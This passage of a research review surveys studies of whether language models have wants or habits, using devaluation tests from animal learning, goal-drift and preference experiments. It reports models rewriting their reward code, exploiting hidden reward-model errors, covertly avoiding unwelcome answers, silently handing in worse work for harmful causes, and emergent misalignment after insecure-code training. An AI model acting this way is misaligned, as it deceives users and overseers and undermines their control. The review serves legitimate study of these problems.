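Both systems do badly in the first row and well in the last, so a test using only those two rows could easily fail to distinguish them. Swapping the close sums between the pots does distinguish them, because it keeps the difficulty the same and affects only the system that favours red.

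Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions for each of four propensities: a preference for red or blue, caution about risk, a preference for company or solitude, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on things one does not know about). They kept the questions easy so that a lack of skill would not affect the answers, and had GPT-4.1 use a written guide to rate the acceptable band for each question. They tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, o1 and members of the Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and DeepSeek families.

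They then instructed each model to lean one way or the other, at seven levels. In most cases the propensity they estimated from its answers followed the instructions closely, with a correlation of 0.9 or more, but for introversion the correlation was only 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.12 for the Nemotron model. These results show that the scale can detect a change in propensity. They are weaker evidence of lasting propensities, since a model that picks red after an instruction to prefer red has mainly shown that it follows instructions. The models' answers without any instruction are better evidence of those, and there Llama 3.2 took far more risks than the others, with a score of −2.79.

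A useful measure should also predict behaviour on tasks not used to produce it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues took 360 reading questions, half of them unanswerable from the text supplied, and trained a statistical predictor to identify which ones a model would get right. They scored it by how often it rated a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. Using ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 capabilities, the predictor averaged 0.673 for models under neutral instructions. Adding a rating for ultracrepidarianism raised this to 0.689, and adding all four propensities raised it to 0.693.

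Romero-Alvarado and colleagues repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks, including law school and civil service exams, none of which was designed to measure propensities. On benchmarks the predictor had not seen, the propensity ratings improved its score by 0.019 on average and helped for ten of twelve models. On benchmarks it had seen, the gain was 0.0015, which could be chance. Combining the two measures therefore helps a little, mostly where prediction is hardest. However, temperament has little chance to affect answers to exam questions, and the researchers expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and in interactions with people.

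### Capability that goes unused

A system's incentives can also affect how much of its skill it uses. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

(actual result − result of random choice) ÷ (result of full use of capabilities − result of random choice).

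The main experiments use simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model has to stack two of them into the tallest tower it can. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. With four blocks to choose from, the tallest two make a tower of 17 cm on average. If a model can measure well enough to find those two but its towers average 16 cm, its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. If it could measure only well enough to average 16.5 cm, the same towers would score 0.67. A low score therefore reflects a failure to use the skill a model has, rather than a lack of skill.

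Measuring a block accurately takes some persistence, because each reading has a random error of around a tenth of the block's height. For a 10 cm block, one reading is typically out by about 1 cm, while the average of 25 readings would be out by about 0.2 cm. Everitt and colleagues told the models that they could measure a block repeatedly, and first tested how accurately each model estimated the height of a single block when that was its only task. They used these errors to simulate the tower that the model could have built if it had measured every block as carefully.

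In other tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or build such towers while a fifth of their actions went wrong and stray Wikipedia passages interrupted them. A final task combined the others. Everitt and colleagues tested each task's component skills separately.

Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not take them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. GPT-4o carried out a building plan almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when it also had to make the plan.

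Everitt and colleagues also tested encouragement and discouragement, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". Encouragement improved its towers and discouragement made them worse, particularly with five blocks, but the encouraged model still fell well short of what its measuring skill allowed. This suggests that the shortfall wasn't due only to a lack of encouragement.

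The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before acting, but dropped them because those models kept inventing the environment's replies. Developers have since replaced all eight scored models with much more capable ones, so the individual scores are out of date, but the method is still usable.

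A model with a low score may still have other goals. Everitt and colleagues scored only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and training may have taught the models to keep answers short or finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block 25 times. High scores can also overstate motivation. Some of the weaker models kept measuring a block because they were stuck repeating the same output, and the researchers concede that counting measurements cannot distinguish this from deliberate effort.

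### What a model will give up

Economists often judge how much a person wants something by what she will give up for it. Someone who says she loves the sea but never spends an afternoon or a bus fare on getting there probably does not love it much. A price test for a language model measures what the model will give up to get or avoid something, and whether it gives up more when more is at stake.

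*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), an early version of this test, used points in place of money. Nine models played a game in which they were told that the highest-scoring option would cause them pain, or that a lower-scoring option would give them pleasure. When the game involved neither, all nine always chose the option with the most points. Four of them switched to avoiding pain or seeking pleasure once the stated intensity passed some threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up points to avoid pain but not to gain pleasure, while GPT-4o mini gave them up in only one of the pleasure conditions.

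In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) replaced pain and pleasure with consequences that could apply to an AI system. A model could choose 1, 2 or 3 and receive that many points, but choosing 3 would bring a shutdown, deletion, less computing power, restricted capabilities or more human oversight. In another version, choosing 2 would earn it free time. The severity ran from 0 to 10, and the researchers asked each question 50 times at every level. They detected no trade-off in 26 of 48 combinations of model and consequence, and counted only four or five of the 48 as coherent (the paper gives both 8.3 and 10.4 per cent).

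This result is harder to interpret because the models were told that their goal was to get as many points as possible. A model that chose 3 at every severity just to follow that instruction would look as if it had no preference about being deleted. A model might also have treated the deletion as fiction, since nothing happened to it after it answered.

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) used a longer task in which models had to trade off coins against content they preferred. Claude Sonnet 3.7 pursued the coins with no sign of conflict. In several runs, Claude Opus 4 found a way to exploit the payments but wrote that it was reluctant to use it, and in one run it barred itself from returning to the rooms where it could do so. This difference counts against every model simply maximising coins, though written reluctance is weak evidence of what a model wants unless its behaviour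 also changes.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had twenty models from ten providers choose one of two tasks and then do it. In one experiment, the options were two batches of the same task, one twice as long as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. Among tasks that required the same amount of output, models were usually more likely to choose the short batch when the task was tedious. A general preference for writing less therefore cannot explain the difference, which was larger in more capable models.

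In a second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Wang and colleagues rated the questions from these choices on the Elo scale used for chess players. Questions whose honest answer the user would probably not welcome rated about 310 points lower than otherwise similar ones, so a model would choose such a question over a similar one about 14 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids the awkward answer instead of softening it.

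Most of the models' favourites were questions that the researchers had written to fit the essays models produce when they can write anything. A labelling model classed 84 per cent of those essays as "contemplative". Wang and colleagues describe the preference for such questions as leisure-seeking. However, a tendency to drift towards contemplative prose could produce both the essays and the preference without the model wanting leisure or anything else.

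Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are emergent, meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them. Developers often reward models for tedious work, so one would not expect reinforcement to produce a dislike of it. The dislike might come from human writing, which contains many complaints about tedious work, and so belong to the assistant's character. They could not check this because they had no access to the corresponding base models.

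Some of the aversion to tedium could also be a response to difficulty. A list of 160 words is harder to sort correctly than one of 80, although the hundredth metaphor need not be harder than the tenth. A model that avoided long lists because it expected to make mistakes would make some of the same choices. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a later experiment that can separate the effect of incentives from that of difficulty. The experiment uses the same kind of choice, adds the option of declining, and varies who benefits: a user who needs the work, a third party, the model itself or nobody. A list is no harder to sort when nobody will read the result, so any effect of changing who benefits comes from the incentive.

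### Whether the preferences hold together

If a model wants some outcome, its choices should be consistent across situations. Mazeika and colleagues argued in 2025 that they are. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) summarises the evidence. When 23 models compared 500 described outcomes in pairs, a numerical ranking fitted their choices well, and the fit improved with scale. The rankings also held after translation into seven languages. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, more capable models were also less prone to cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

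Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that this test is too easy because one can fit a ranking to almost any fixed set of choices. They think a better test is whether the ranking also holds for new choices. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, then had models compare every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. A coherent model should choose the better versions at least as often as the worse ones.

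The models kept all seven versions in order in only 59.5 per cent of cases on average. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 80.1 per cent when it reasoned before answering. The models ranked the versions correctly 97.3 per cent of the time when comparing them directly, so the errors came from comparing them with other outcomes. Results were worst on subjects where people disagree, such as religion and personal freedom, and best on saving lives and species.

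Larger models did not consistently keep the order more often. Of three GPT-5.4 models without reasoning, the smallest kept it in 25.3 per cent of cases, the middle one in 54.1 and the largest in 41.3. With reasoning, these figures rose to 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that coherent values emerge simply because models grow. The evidence for the trend that Wang and colleagues found is also weaker than it first appears. Some models strongly favoured an option for its position, whether first or second. Without those models, the rank correlation between capability and coherence was weak enough to be due to chance, although the ordinary correlation remained.

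However, the 59.5 per cent figure makes the models look more erratic than they are. Seven versions have six steps between them, and a small dip at any step counts as a failure. If the steps were independent, a model that got each one right 92 per cent of the time would keep the whole order in about 60 per cent of cases. Ajayi and colleagues found that choices mostly rose with desirability and that a version's position helped predict held-out choices. The preferences of the models they tested seem to follow desirability overall, but not reliably from one version to the next.

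Studies of risk show similarly mixed results. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose investments. All were averse to risk, to varying degrees, and all rejected options that were worse in every respect. But their attitudes shifted with the wording of the prompt, and how much they preferred one option to another could depend on which others were available. Buchanan and Foster also trained a chosen attitude to risk into a model, so developers can set at least this propensity. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had found several models that leaned towards risk by default. The two studies may disagree because they tested different models or because they asked different questions. If the questions explain the disagreement, it would be harder to infer a fixed desire for safety or adventure from either test.

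A model that chooses incoherently can still have wants, just as people still get hungry even though they choose differently when someone rewords a question. But incoherence makes it harder to say what a model wants, or to predict from one set of choices what it will do in another.

### Whether a preferred outcome makes a model try harder

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work for the outcomes they choose. They asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving the lives of people from different countries or adopting various policies. Rankings based on these choices predicted 94 per cent of the choices the researchers had set aside. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for a supposed competition, in which a sponsor would fund a given outcome if the model's entry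 won.

Three other models judged the entries in pairs, without knowing which outcome each entry was written for. If the rankings reflected motivation, the models should have written better entries for the outcomes they ranked highest. Zhou and Ackerman ran other comparisons on the same tasks to check that the models could vary the quality of their writing and that the judges could detect the difference.

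| Version of the prompt | Compared with | Share of decided comparisons it won |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high | One it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A plea for effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The prospect of saving the people the models had ranked highest made no reliable difference to any model's work on any of the four tasks. The plea for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, leading to longer texts with rarer words, more fluent translations and more specific proposals for preventing future incidents. So the models were capable of better work, as in the block experiments, but their favourite outcomes did not lead them to produce it.

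Harmful plans made the entries worse, so the models did not ignore the sponsor's plans altogether. This makes it less likely that they did not believe in the sponsor. A more plausible explanation is that the models had learned how to respond to requests for effort and to harmful projects, which are both common in assistant training, but had learned no such response to a moderately better or worse charity. The ranking may reflect real dispositions to choose, but on this evidence they differ from a person's desire to save someone, which would affect both the choice and the work.

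### Deliberate mistakes

The entries written for harmful causes raise an older question about skill. Aristotle observed in book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a deliberate error is preferable to an accidental one in a craft, while the reverse holds for the virtues. Philippa Foot's 1978 essay "Virtues and Vices" illustrates this with a teacher who misspells a word on the blackboard to explain a common mistake. If someone doubts her spelling, she can settle the doubt by saying she did it on purpose. The same answer would not help a man accused of cruelty. Foot concluded that a virtue involves the will, whereas a skill is only a capacity.

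We can also sort dispositions by whether a deliberate failure counts against them. A chess teacher who loses to a child on purpose is no worse at chess. But a friend who mocks someone on purpose is a worse friend than one who does it by accident, because deliberate mockery is evidence of what he wants.

A coach may be acting kindly when he is deliberately harsh with a runner because gentler advice has not stopped her from training on an injured ankle. Under Foot's test, his harshness would count against him only if he meant to hurt her or did not mind hurting her. This is one reason why counting gentle sentences is a poor way to measure kindness.

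By this test, the weak competition entries for harmful causes do not count against the models' writing skill, because the same models wrote better entries when no cause was mentioned and a harmful cause did not make the writing task harder. It is less clear whether the weak entries show good character. Declining to help a harmful project can be a virtue, but handing in poor work without saying so is a form of deception. Zhou and Ackerman removed open refusals before comparing the entries, so the effect they measured comes only from texts that looked like ordinary attempts.

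We can often find out whether a person's mistake was deliberate by asking them, but a model's answer may be no more than a plausible explanation. It is more reliable to vary the incentives while keeping the difficulty fixed. If the errors disappear when the harmful sponsor is removed from the task, a lack of skill did not cause them. They still may not have been deliberate in Foot's sense, because mentioning a harmful project may have triggered the short, guarded style that models have learned to use for such topics.

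### A habit can respond to incentives

The same doubt applies to every propensity in these experiments. For example, the model that gives forbidden advice in 30 per cent of conversations does so in only 2 per cent of those that mention monitoring. It may work out that someone would catch it and prefer to avoid that, which would be a want. Or training may have penalised such advice mainly in conversations with certain phrases, such as a notice that staff review the logs, so that those phrases now trigger a refusal. Both explanations fit the two percentages, and either would count as a propensity under the definition that Voudouris and colleagues propose.

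Giving up points can be a habit as well. Mikaelson and colleagues note that in the earlier experiment with pain and pleasure, some models treated "extremely mild" pain as severe, possibly because of the word "extremely". A model that gives up points whenever it reads a strong word would seem to be making a sensible trade-off with most descriptions of pain. To detect the habit, one would have to change the outcome but keep the strong word, rather than raise the stated intensity further. For example, one could tell the model that the extreme pain has been cancelled and see whether it still gives up the points.

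## Whether behaviour changes when its outcome loses value or its usual means fail

Psychologists who study animal learning use a similar procedure, called outcome devaluation, as the standard way to tell a want from a habit. They teach a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food worthless to the rat while it is away from the lever. The rat should press less when it next sees the lever if it had been pressing because it wanted the food, but as much as before if the sight of the lever triggers the pressing.

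### Making a food worthless

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) described two experiments in which hungry rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind for free. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. According to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), the rats had earned sucrose pellets, and the aversion came from several pairings with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed the lever less than the control group, although a later test confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

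The lever produced no food during this test, because otherwise a rat that pressed out of habit could have received a sickening pellet and learned from it to stop. Without pellets, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing brings pellets and that pellets make it ill.

Adams reported in 1982 that long training made rats less sensitive to devaluation, so an action that starts as a means to food can become a habit. Dickinson later argued that the habit comes from the steady rate at which a well-trained rat presses the lever, rather than from the number of presses. At a steady rate, the rat no longer sees that pressing more brings more food and pressing less brings less. He noted that short training could also produce a habit if extra presses earned little extra food.

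This information can also disappear during a network's training, because once every answer to a question flatters the user, the rewards no longer show what a frank answer would have earned. But under the simple formula from the first section, training then neither strengthens nor weakens flattery, whether a habit or a want produces it. Long training would turn the want into a habit only if something else, such as updates to shared weights, wore away the network's expectation of what flattery brings.

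### When the outcome has not really lost its value

Satiation devalues a food without making the animal ill. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, each rat had an hour's free access to the food it had learned to earn, then a three-minute test in which it could press the lever but got no food. On another day, it had an hour with ordinary chow before the same test. Comparing the two days shows whether the rat presses less because it has had enough of that particular food or because it is full. The study also identified a kind of learning that is insensitive to devaluation from the start, so a habit need not begin as behaviour driven by wanting the outcome.

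Researchers have had trouble producing habits in people this way. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues in which people pressed keys to earn two foods, then ate one until it no longer appealed. People with one day of training pressed less for that food, while people with three days of training kept pressing for it. Three later studies failed to reproduce the difference. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* also found no effect of repetition on habitual responding, although people said the actions they had repeated more often felt more automatic.

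Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that some people who seemed to act out of habit still wanted the food. These people knew that nobody would make them eat it during the test, and they might have liked to take it home. The researchers therefore used money instead of food, and made one of the two outcomes cost money rather than earn it. Among the 107 people in the main analysis, those trained for three days were no more habitual than those trained for one. Most people in both groups adjusted their responses. Failing to adjust was more common among people for whom the devaluation had worked less well and among those who had misunderstood the instructions.

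A rat may also carry on because it hasn't found out that the food has changed. Balleine and colleagues trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Half received the lithium injection straight after drinking, and the rest six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In a test the next day, the rats injected straight away performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as much. In another experiment, every rat was injected straight away, and half then tasted the sugar again before the test. The rats that had tasted it again cut back on the first action, so the other rats' persistence with that action didn't show that it was a habit.

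A devaluation test can also miss a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people responded habitually when they had to answer quickly, but the same people adjusted to the new outcomes when they had more time. A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering may likewise override a habit that it would show if it had to answer immediately, so the test should include answers given with and without written reasoning.

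### A version for machines

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose an outcome devaluation test for AI agents. They ask when an experiment on a machine can provide evidence about a human disorder, using compulsive behaviour as an example. They distinguish abilities, which this report calls skills, from dispositions, which are what a machine does when its abilities are intact. Dispositions therefore include both habits and wants. A devaluation test needs to check abilities as well, because a rat too ill to reach the lever would also stop pressing it.

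In their design, an agent earns rewards for responding to particular cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenter then makes an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it or by telling the agent. The agent gets no feedback during the test, just as the rats got no food.

An agent that keeps responding might have a strong habit or only a weak record of which response earns which outcome. Schulz and Scheuber derive different predictions from these two explanations.

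| Test | Weak record of outcomes | Strong habit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief and long training | The agent persists about equally after both | It persists only after long training |
| Test which response earns which outcome | Its knowledge is poor | Its knowledge is intact |
| Switch off the link from cue to response | It still persists | It stops |

They have not run this experiment. Switching off the link would require an agent whose goals and habits depend on distinguishable parts, and they say current architectures rarely have such parts.

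Silent devaluation has a further problem if the agent is a language model trained by policy gradients. Under Williams's rule, each weight change is proportional to the reward, so a phase in which every reward is zero changes nothing. A model that wanted high scores would come out of this phase unchanged, like a rat that had not yet tasted the sugar again. If the developers kept the drift penalty, it would pull the model back towards its starting point, whether the behaviour came from a habit or a want. The experimenter would have to let the model observe the loss of reward, for instance by displaying its score in the text it reads.

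Telling the model avoids this problem, but the model may then simply continue a familiar story, because its training text includes many stories about people who stop working when the pay stops. Schulz and Scheuber illustrate this with an earlier study in which GPT-4 completed an anxiety questionnaire. Its score rose after it read accounts of traumatic events and fell again after it read relaxation exercises. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers to predict how a person would score after reading the same texts. The predictions matched the direction and size of both changes, so GPT-4's scores could reflect just what its training text says about anxious people. The match does not rule out an anxiety-like state, since a model in that state could give the same answers.

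One suggested test for a behaviour that training has built into the weights is to compare the trained model with a "told copy", which is the model from before that training with the training examples, or a description of them, in its input. If the two models behave alike, the effect of training is indistinguishable from the effect of the added input. If they behave differently, training has probably added something, provided that the told copy can use such input on other tasks.

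Schulz and Scheuber also audited 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them. Thirty-six at least partly met their standard for showing that something in the machine's history had caused a change. None of the studies of machines trained on text used a forecast or a told copy to rule out that the machine was continuing that text. They classed the states in 27 studies as untested against this explanation. The explanation did not apply to nine others, because the machine either had never trained on text or had read the same input in every condition. The remaining seven induced no state. Two language models coded the studies. No human coder has checked the coding, but the models agreed on the class of 41 studies.

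### A model that flatters for ratings

In an invented example, a company shows its assistant the user's star rating after every conversation and rewards high ratings in training. The assistant comes to overpraise 80 per cent of the mediocre poems users send it. Researchers then tell it that the company has stopped recording ratings. The table gives the share of answers that would overpraise the work for each of four possible dispositions.

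| What the assistant has | Ratings count | Ratings no longer count | Ratings no longer count, and the user hates praise | The user asks for a flattering toast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the skill of flattery | 5% | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| A habit of flattering | 80% | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| A want for high ratings | 80% | 20% | 20% | 95% |
| A want for pleased users | 80% | 80% | 15% | 95% |

Asking the assistant for a toast tests whether it can flatter, a skill that should remain whatever happens to the ratings. An assistant with only the skill would rarely flatter a user who shares a poem. If the ratings are cancelled, an assistant that wants ratings should stop flattering, while one that flatters from habit should continue. An assistant that wants to please users would also continue, because it never cared about ratings. Continued flattery might therefore come from a desire the researchers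 haven't thought of. Testing the assistant with a user who hates praise can distinguish a desire to please from a habit, because an assistant that wants to please this user would stop flattering.

Suppose instead that the announcement cuts overpraise to 50 per cent. Half of the flattery could come from habit and half from a want for ratings, which would give 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50. Or all of it could come from the want, which would give the same sum if the assistant thought there was an even chance that the announcement was false. The researchers would need to measure belief separately, perhaps by having the assistant predict whether the company will store the next rating. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had the same difficulty with people for whom devaluation had only partly worked.

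The announcement could also trigger a habit of writing more bluntly, much as a notice about monitoring could trigger refusals. As a control, the researchers could announce that the company has stopped recording response times, which corresponds to the aversion to the free food. As another, they could convey the loss of ratings in an unfamiliar way, such as an error message where the stars normally appear. The told copy would be the assistant from before this training, with a description of the ratings scheme in its input. If its flattery also fell from 80 to 20 per cent when the researchers cancelled the ratings, they could not attribute the pattern to the reward training.

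### Giving a model what it wants in advance

The researchers could also guarantee the assistant five stars whatever it wrote. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes something similar for practical reasons. It compares an AI's unintended desire for reward to hunger, which is harmless in people who can eat without stealing. Developers would look for a guaranteed reward that the AI values about as much as, say, a 99 per cent chance of the easily provided thing it wants most. They would then give the AI this reward after every task unless they caught it undermining their control.

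If wanting reward was distorting the AI's work, guaranteeing the reward should let its other motives guide its behaviour. An AI that cared about being useful might then stop cheating on tests. One that had relied on reward to keep going might give up after its code failed for the tenth time. Redwood Research expects some cheating to persist, either because it is a hardwired habit or because the AI is mistaken about what its developers intended. A guaranteed reward would remove neither, so any cheating that remains after satiation is evidence about its cause.

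The post reports only two informal trials, in which Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences. In one it reluctantly chose a $50 charity donation, with $5 more for doing the task well, and in the other it declined to choose. The trials recorded what the model said about its preferences but did not test whether a guaranteed reward would change how it does the task.

Guaranteeing the assistant a five-star rating also differs from feeding a rat its fill, because the rat no longer values the pellets, whereas the assistant may value five stars as much as ever but no longer needs flattery to get them. Psychologists use the term "contingency degradation" for weakening or reversing the link between an action and its outcome. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three experiments in which pressing a key first made a reward more likely, then less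 likely. People with three days of training reduced their pressing just as much as people with less training, so this method has not shown that practice makes people's behaviour habitual either.

### Carrying on after the goal has changed

Language-model agents sometimes keep pursuing an outcome after it has stopped mattering. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund, with the main goal of reducing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. In one set of runs, they instructed each agent to pursue profit until it met a target, then return to the main goal and sell its high-emission stocks.

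GPT-4o mini often failed to switch back after only sixteen simulated quarters of pursuing profit, and all four models drifted more after longer periods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. Across 240 runs that required a switch, its purchases never drifted towards the old goal, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. In the hardest conditions, however, it sometimes kept a few stocks it should have sold. The agents generally drifted more in what they failed to sell than in what they bought.

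The agents may have come to want profit for its own sake. Arike and colleagues call this intrinsification and designed the experiment to look for early signs of it. The agents might also have forgotten their instructions or repeated what they had been doing. To test the effect of distance from the instructions, the researchers replaced the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token. Drift mostly fell well below its original level. They then restored the user messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. The agents drifted more when the transcript contained more of this random text.

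Presumably none of the models had a motivation to write gibberish, so this result suggests that they were copying the pattern in front of them. Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. In runs that combined a switch with pressure from emails and news articles, GPT-4o mini usually described its goal at the end as something close to profit. That could be a sign of intrinsification, but a model continuing a transcript about profit would probably describe its goal the same way.

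These goals came from a prompt, and the profit-seeking built up within one conversation. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish changes that disappear in a new conversation from changes in the weights, which remain. A habit of kindness or flattery learned through reward would be a change in the weights, and Arike and colleagues did not test any such habit. All four models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so their scores are mainly useful as examples of how an agent can look committed to a goal it is only repeating.

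*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines whether a language-model agent still picks up a key when it has no use for it. The agent moved around a grid and always succeeded when it had to fetch a key to unlock a door. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. In another grid, it could choose between two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, and it picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time. An agent unaffected by the key would have done so about half the time.

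The attraction to keys looks like a habit that persists when keys have no use, possibly one learned from text about games in which keys open doors. But the two routes were equally short, so taking the key added no steps, and an agent motivated to reach the goal might have taken it in case a door appeared. Placing the key on a longer route would show whether the agent would take extra steps to get it.

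Persistence after a setback is also ambiguous. Everitt and colleagues describe a task in which an agent builds a tower of 15 blocks that collapses once it reaches a set height. The agent can give up or start again, and they treat starting again as a natural sign of goal-directedness. An agent that stacked any block it saw would start again too. Replacing the blocks with books would make the test harder to pass by habit, because the agent would use the books only if it was trying to build something tall.

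### Reaching the same outcome in a new way

An early experiment shows how difficult it can be to identify the outcome an agent pursues. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs from left to right and jumps past obstacles. The network earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the network often ran past it to the end. It still handled the obstacles competently, so it had kept its skill at the game.

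This result is evidence against a strong want for the coin, but it fits both a habit of running right and a want to reach the end of the level. Running right always led to the end during training, and the coin was there, so the rewards could not distinguish the two. Reversing the level to put the end on the left would help tell them apart. A network with the habit would run right into the wall, while one that wanted to reach the end would turn left. The second network might still fail to reach the end because it had never learned to jump to the left, so the researchers would need to test that skill separately.

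Using an untrained means to reach a familiar outcome is better evidence of a want. Schulz and Scheuber's audit includes a possible case, a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues. They trained language models on a series of tasks in which the models could get the reward without doing the task. The models then rewrote a mock-up of the code that computed their reward, rarely but often enough to measure. They may have wanted reward and seen another way to get it, or they may have learned a general habit of taking any shortcut they noticed. Denison and colleagues did not run a told copy, so the models could also have been continuing a familiar story about an AI that cheats.

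Marks, Treutlein and colleagues looked at many more means in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained a model further to predict the text of documents they had generated, which described 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. One supposed error was to score recipes higher if they contained chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors. The model also exploited errors from the other five, which it had only read about.

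If the model had acquired a motivation to get high scores from reward models, it could have used the documents to find new ways of getting them. A fixed set of 47 habits would not extend to the other five errors. But the documents might have taught the model those five behaviours directly, if they portrayed assistants that add chocolate to everything. Or training on the 47 behaviours might have led the model to adopt the character of the assistant the documents describe, including the other five behaviours. Marks and colleagues later described this kind of process as persona selection. Five untrained errors are too few to show how far the pattern extends.

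Comparing the model before and after it learned to exploit the 47 errors would show how much of its behaviour on the other five came from the documents alone. Giving another copy the documents and the 47 kinds of example in its input, instead of training it on them, would show whether reading about the errors was enough. Researchers could also devalue the means by telling the trained model that someone has corrected the chocolate error and that the grader now marks such recipes down. A model motivated by high scores should then leave chocolate out of its next curry, while one imitating the assistants in the documents would probably still include it.

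## Whether training can teach a behaviour without the motive

Language models trained on identical answers can turn out differently, depending on whether the training examples include a legitimate reason for those answers. Researchers have used this to study whether training can teach a behaviour without the motive that usually goes with it. Similarly, a locksmithing student and a burglar make the same movements to open a lock, but only the burglar's reveal much about his character.

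### Insecure code, with and without a reason

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) returns to an experiment that Jan Betley and others published in 2025. Betley's group trained GPT-4o further on coding requests, using answers with security flaws that the users had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. The model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers used the term "emergent misalignment" for this generally harmful or deceptive behaviour produced by narrow training. On eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, about 20 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, and 65 per cent when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

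The researchers also trained two kinds of control model, one on secure code and the other on the same insecure code in examples where the user requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither became broadly misaligned. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) later tested models trained on the legitimate-purpose examples and found that they wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without the stated purpose.

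Learning to write insecure code is therefore not enough to make a model malicious. The persona selection model, which holds that training selects a character, offers one explanation. Suppose a helpful assistant would slip a flaw into a user's code 1 per cent of the time and a malicious one would do so 60 per cent of the time. Training on an unrequested flaw then multiplies the odds of the malicious character over the helpful one by 60. But if a teacher asks for flawed code and both characters would supply it 90 per cent of the time, training on that code leaves the odds unchanged.

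Other groups have since found emergent misalignment in small models trained on bad advice, in models that reason before answering, and in models trained on examples of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Tan and colleagues also produced some misalignment by training models to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. These answers are harmless, so the models were not simply extending harmful conduct from one subject to others. Tan and colleagues suggest that the models still treated the odd answers as signs of bad intent.

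*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training. Erosion may contribute, but it alone does not explain why training on the same code caused so little misalignment when the users had asked for it. According to Dubiński and colleagues, a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues found that networks represent broad and narrow misalignment differently and learn the broad kind by default. If so, developers who want to teach only the narrow behaviour must actively prevent the broad change.

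### Adding an instruction and then removing it

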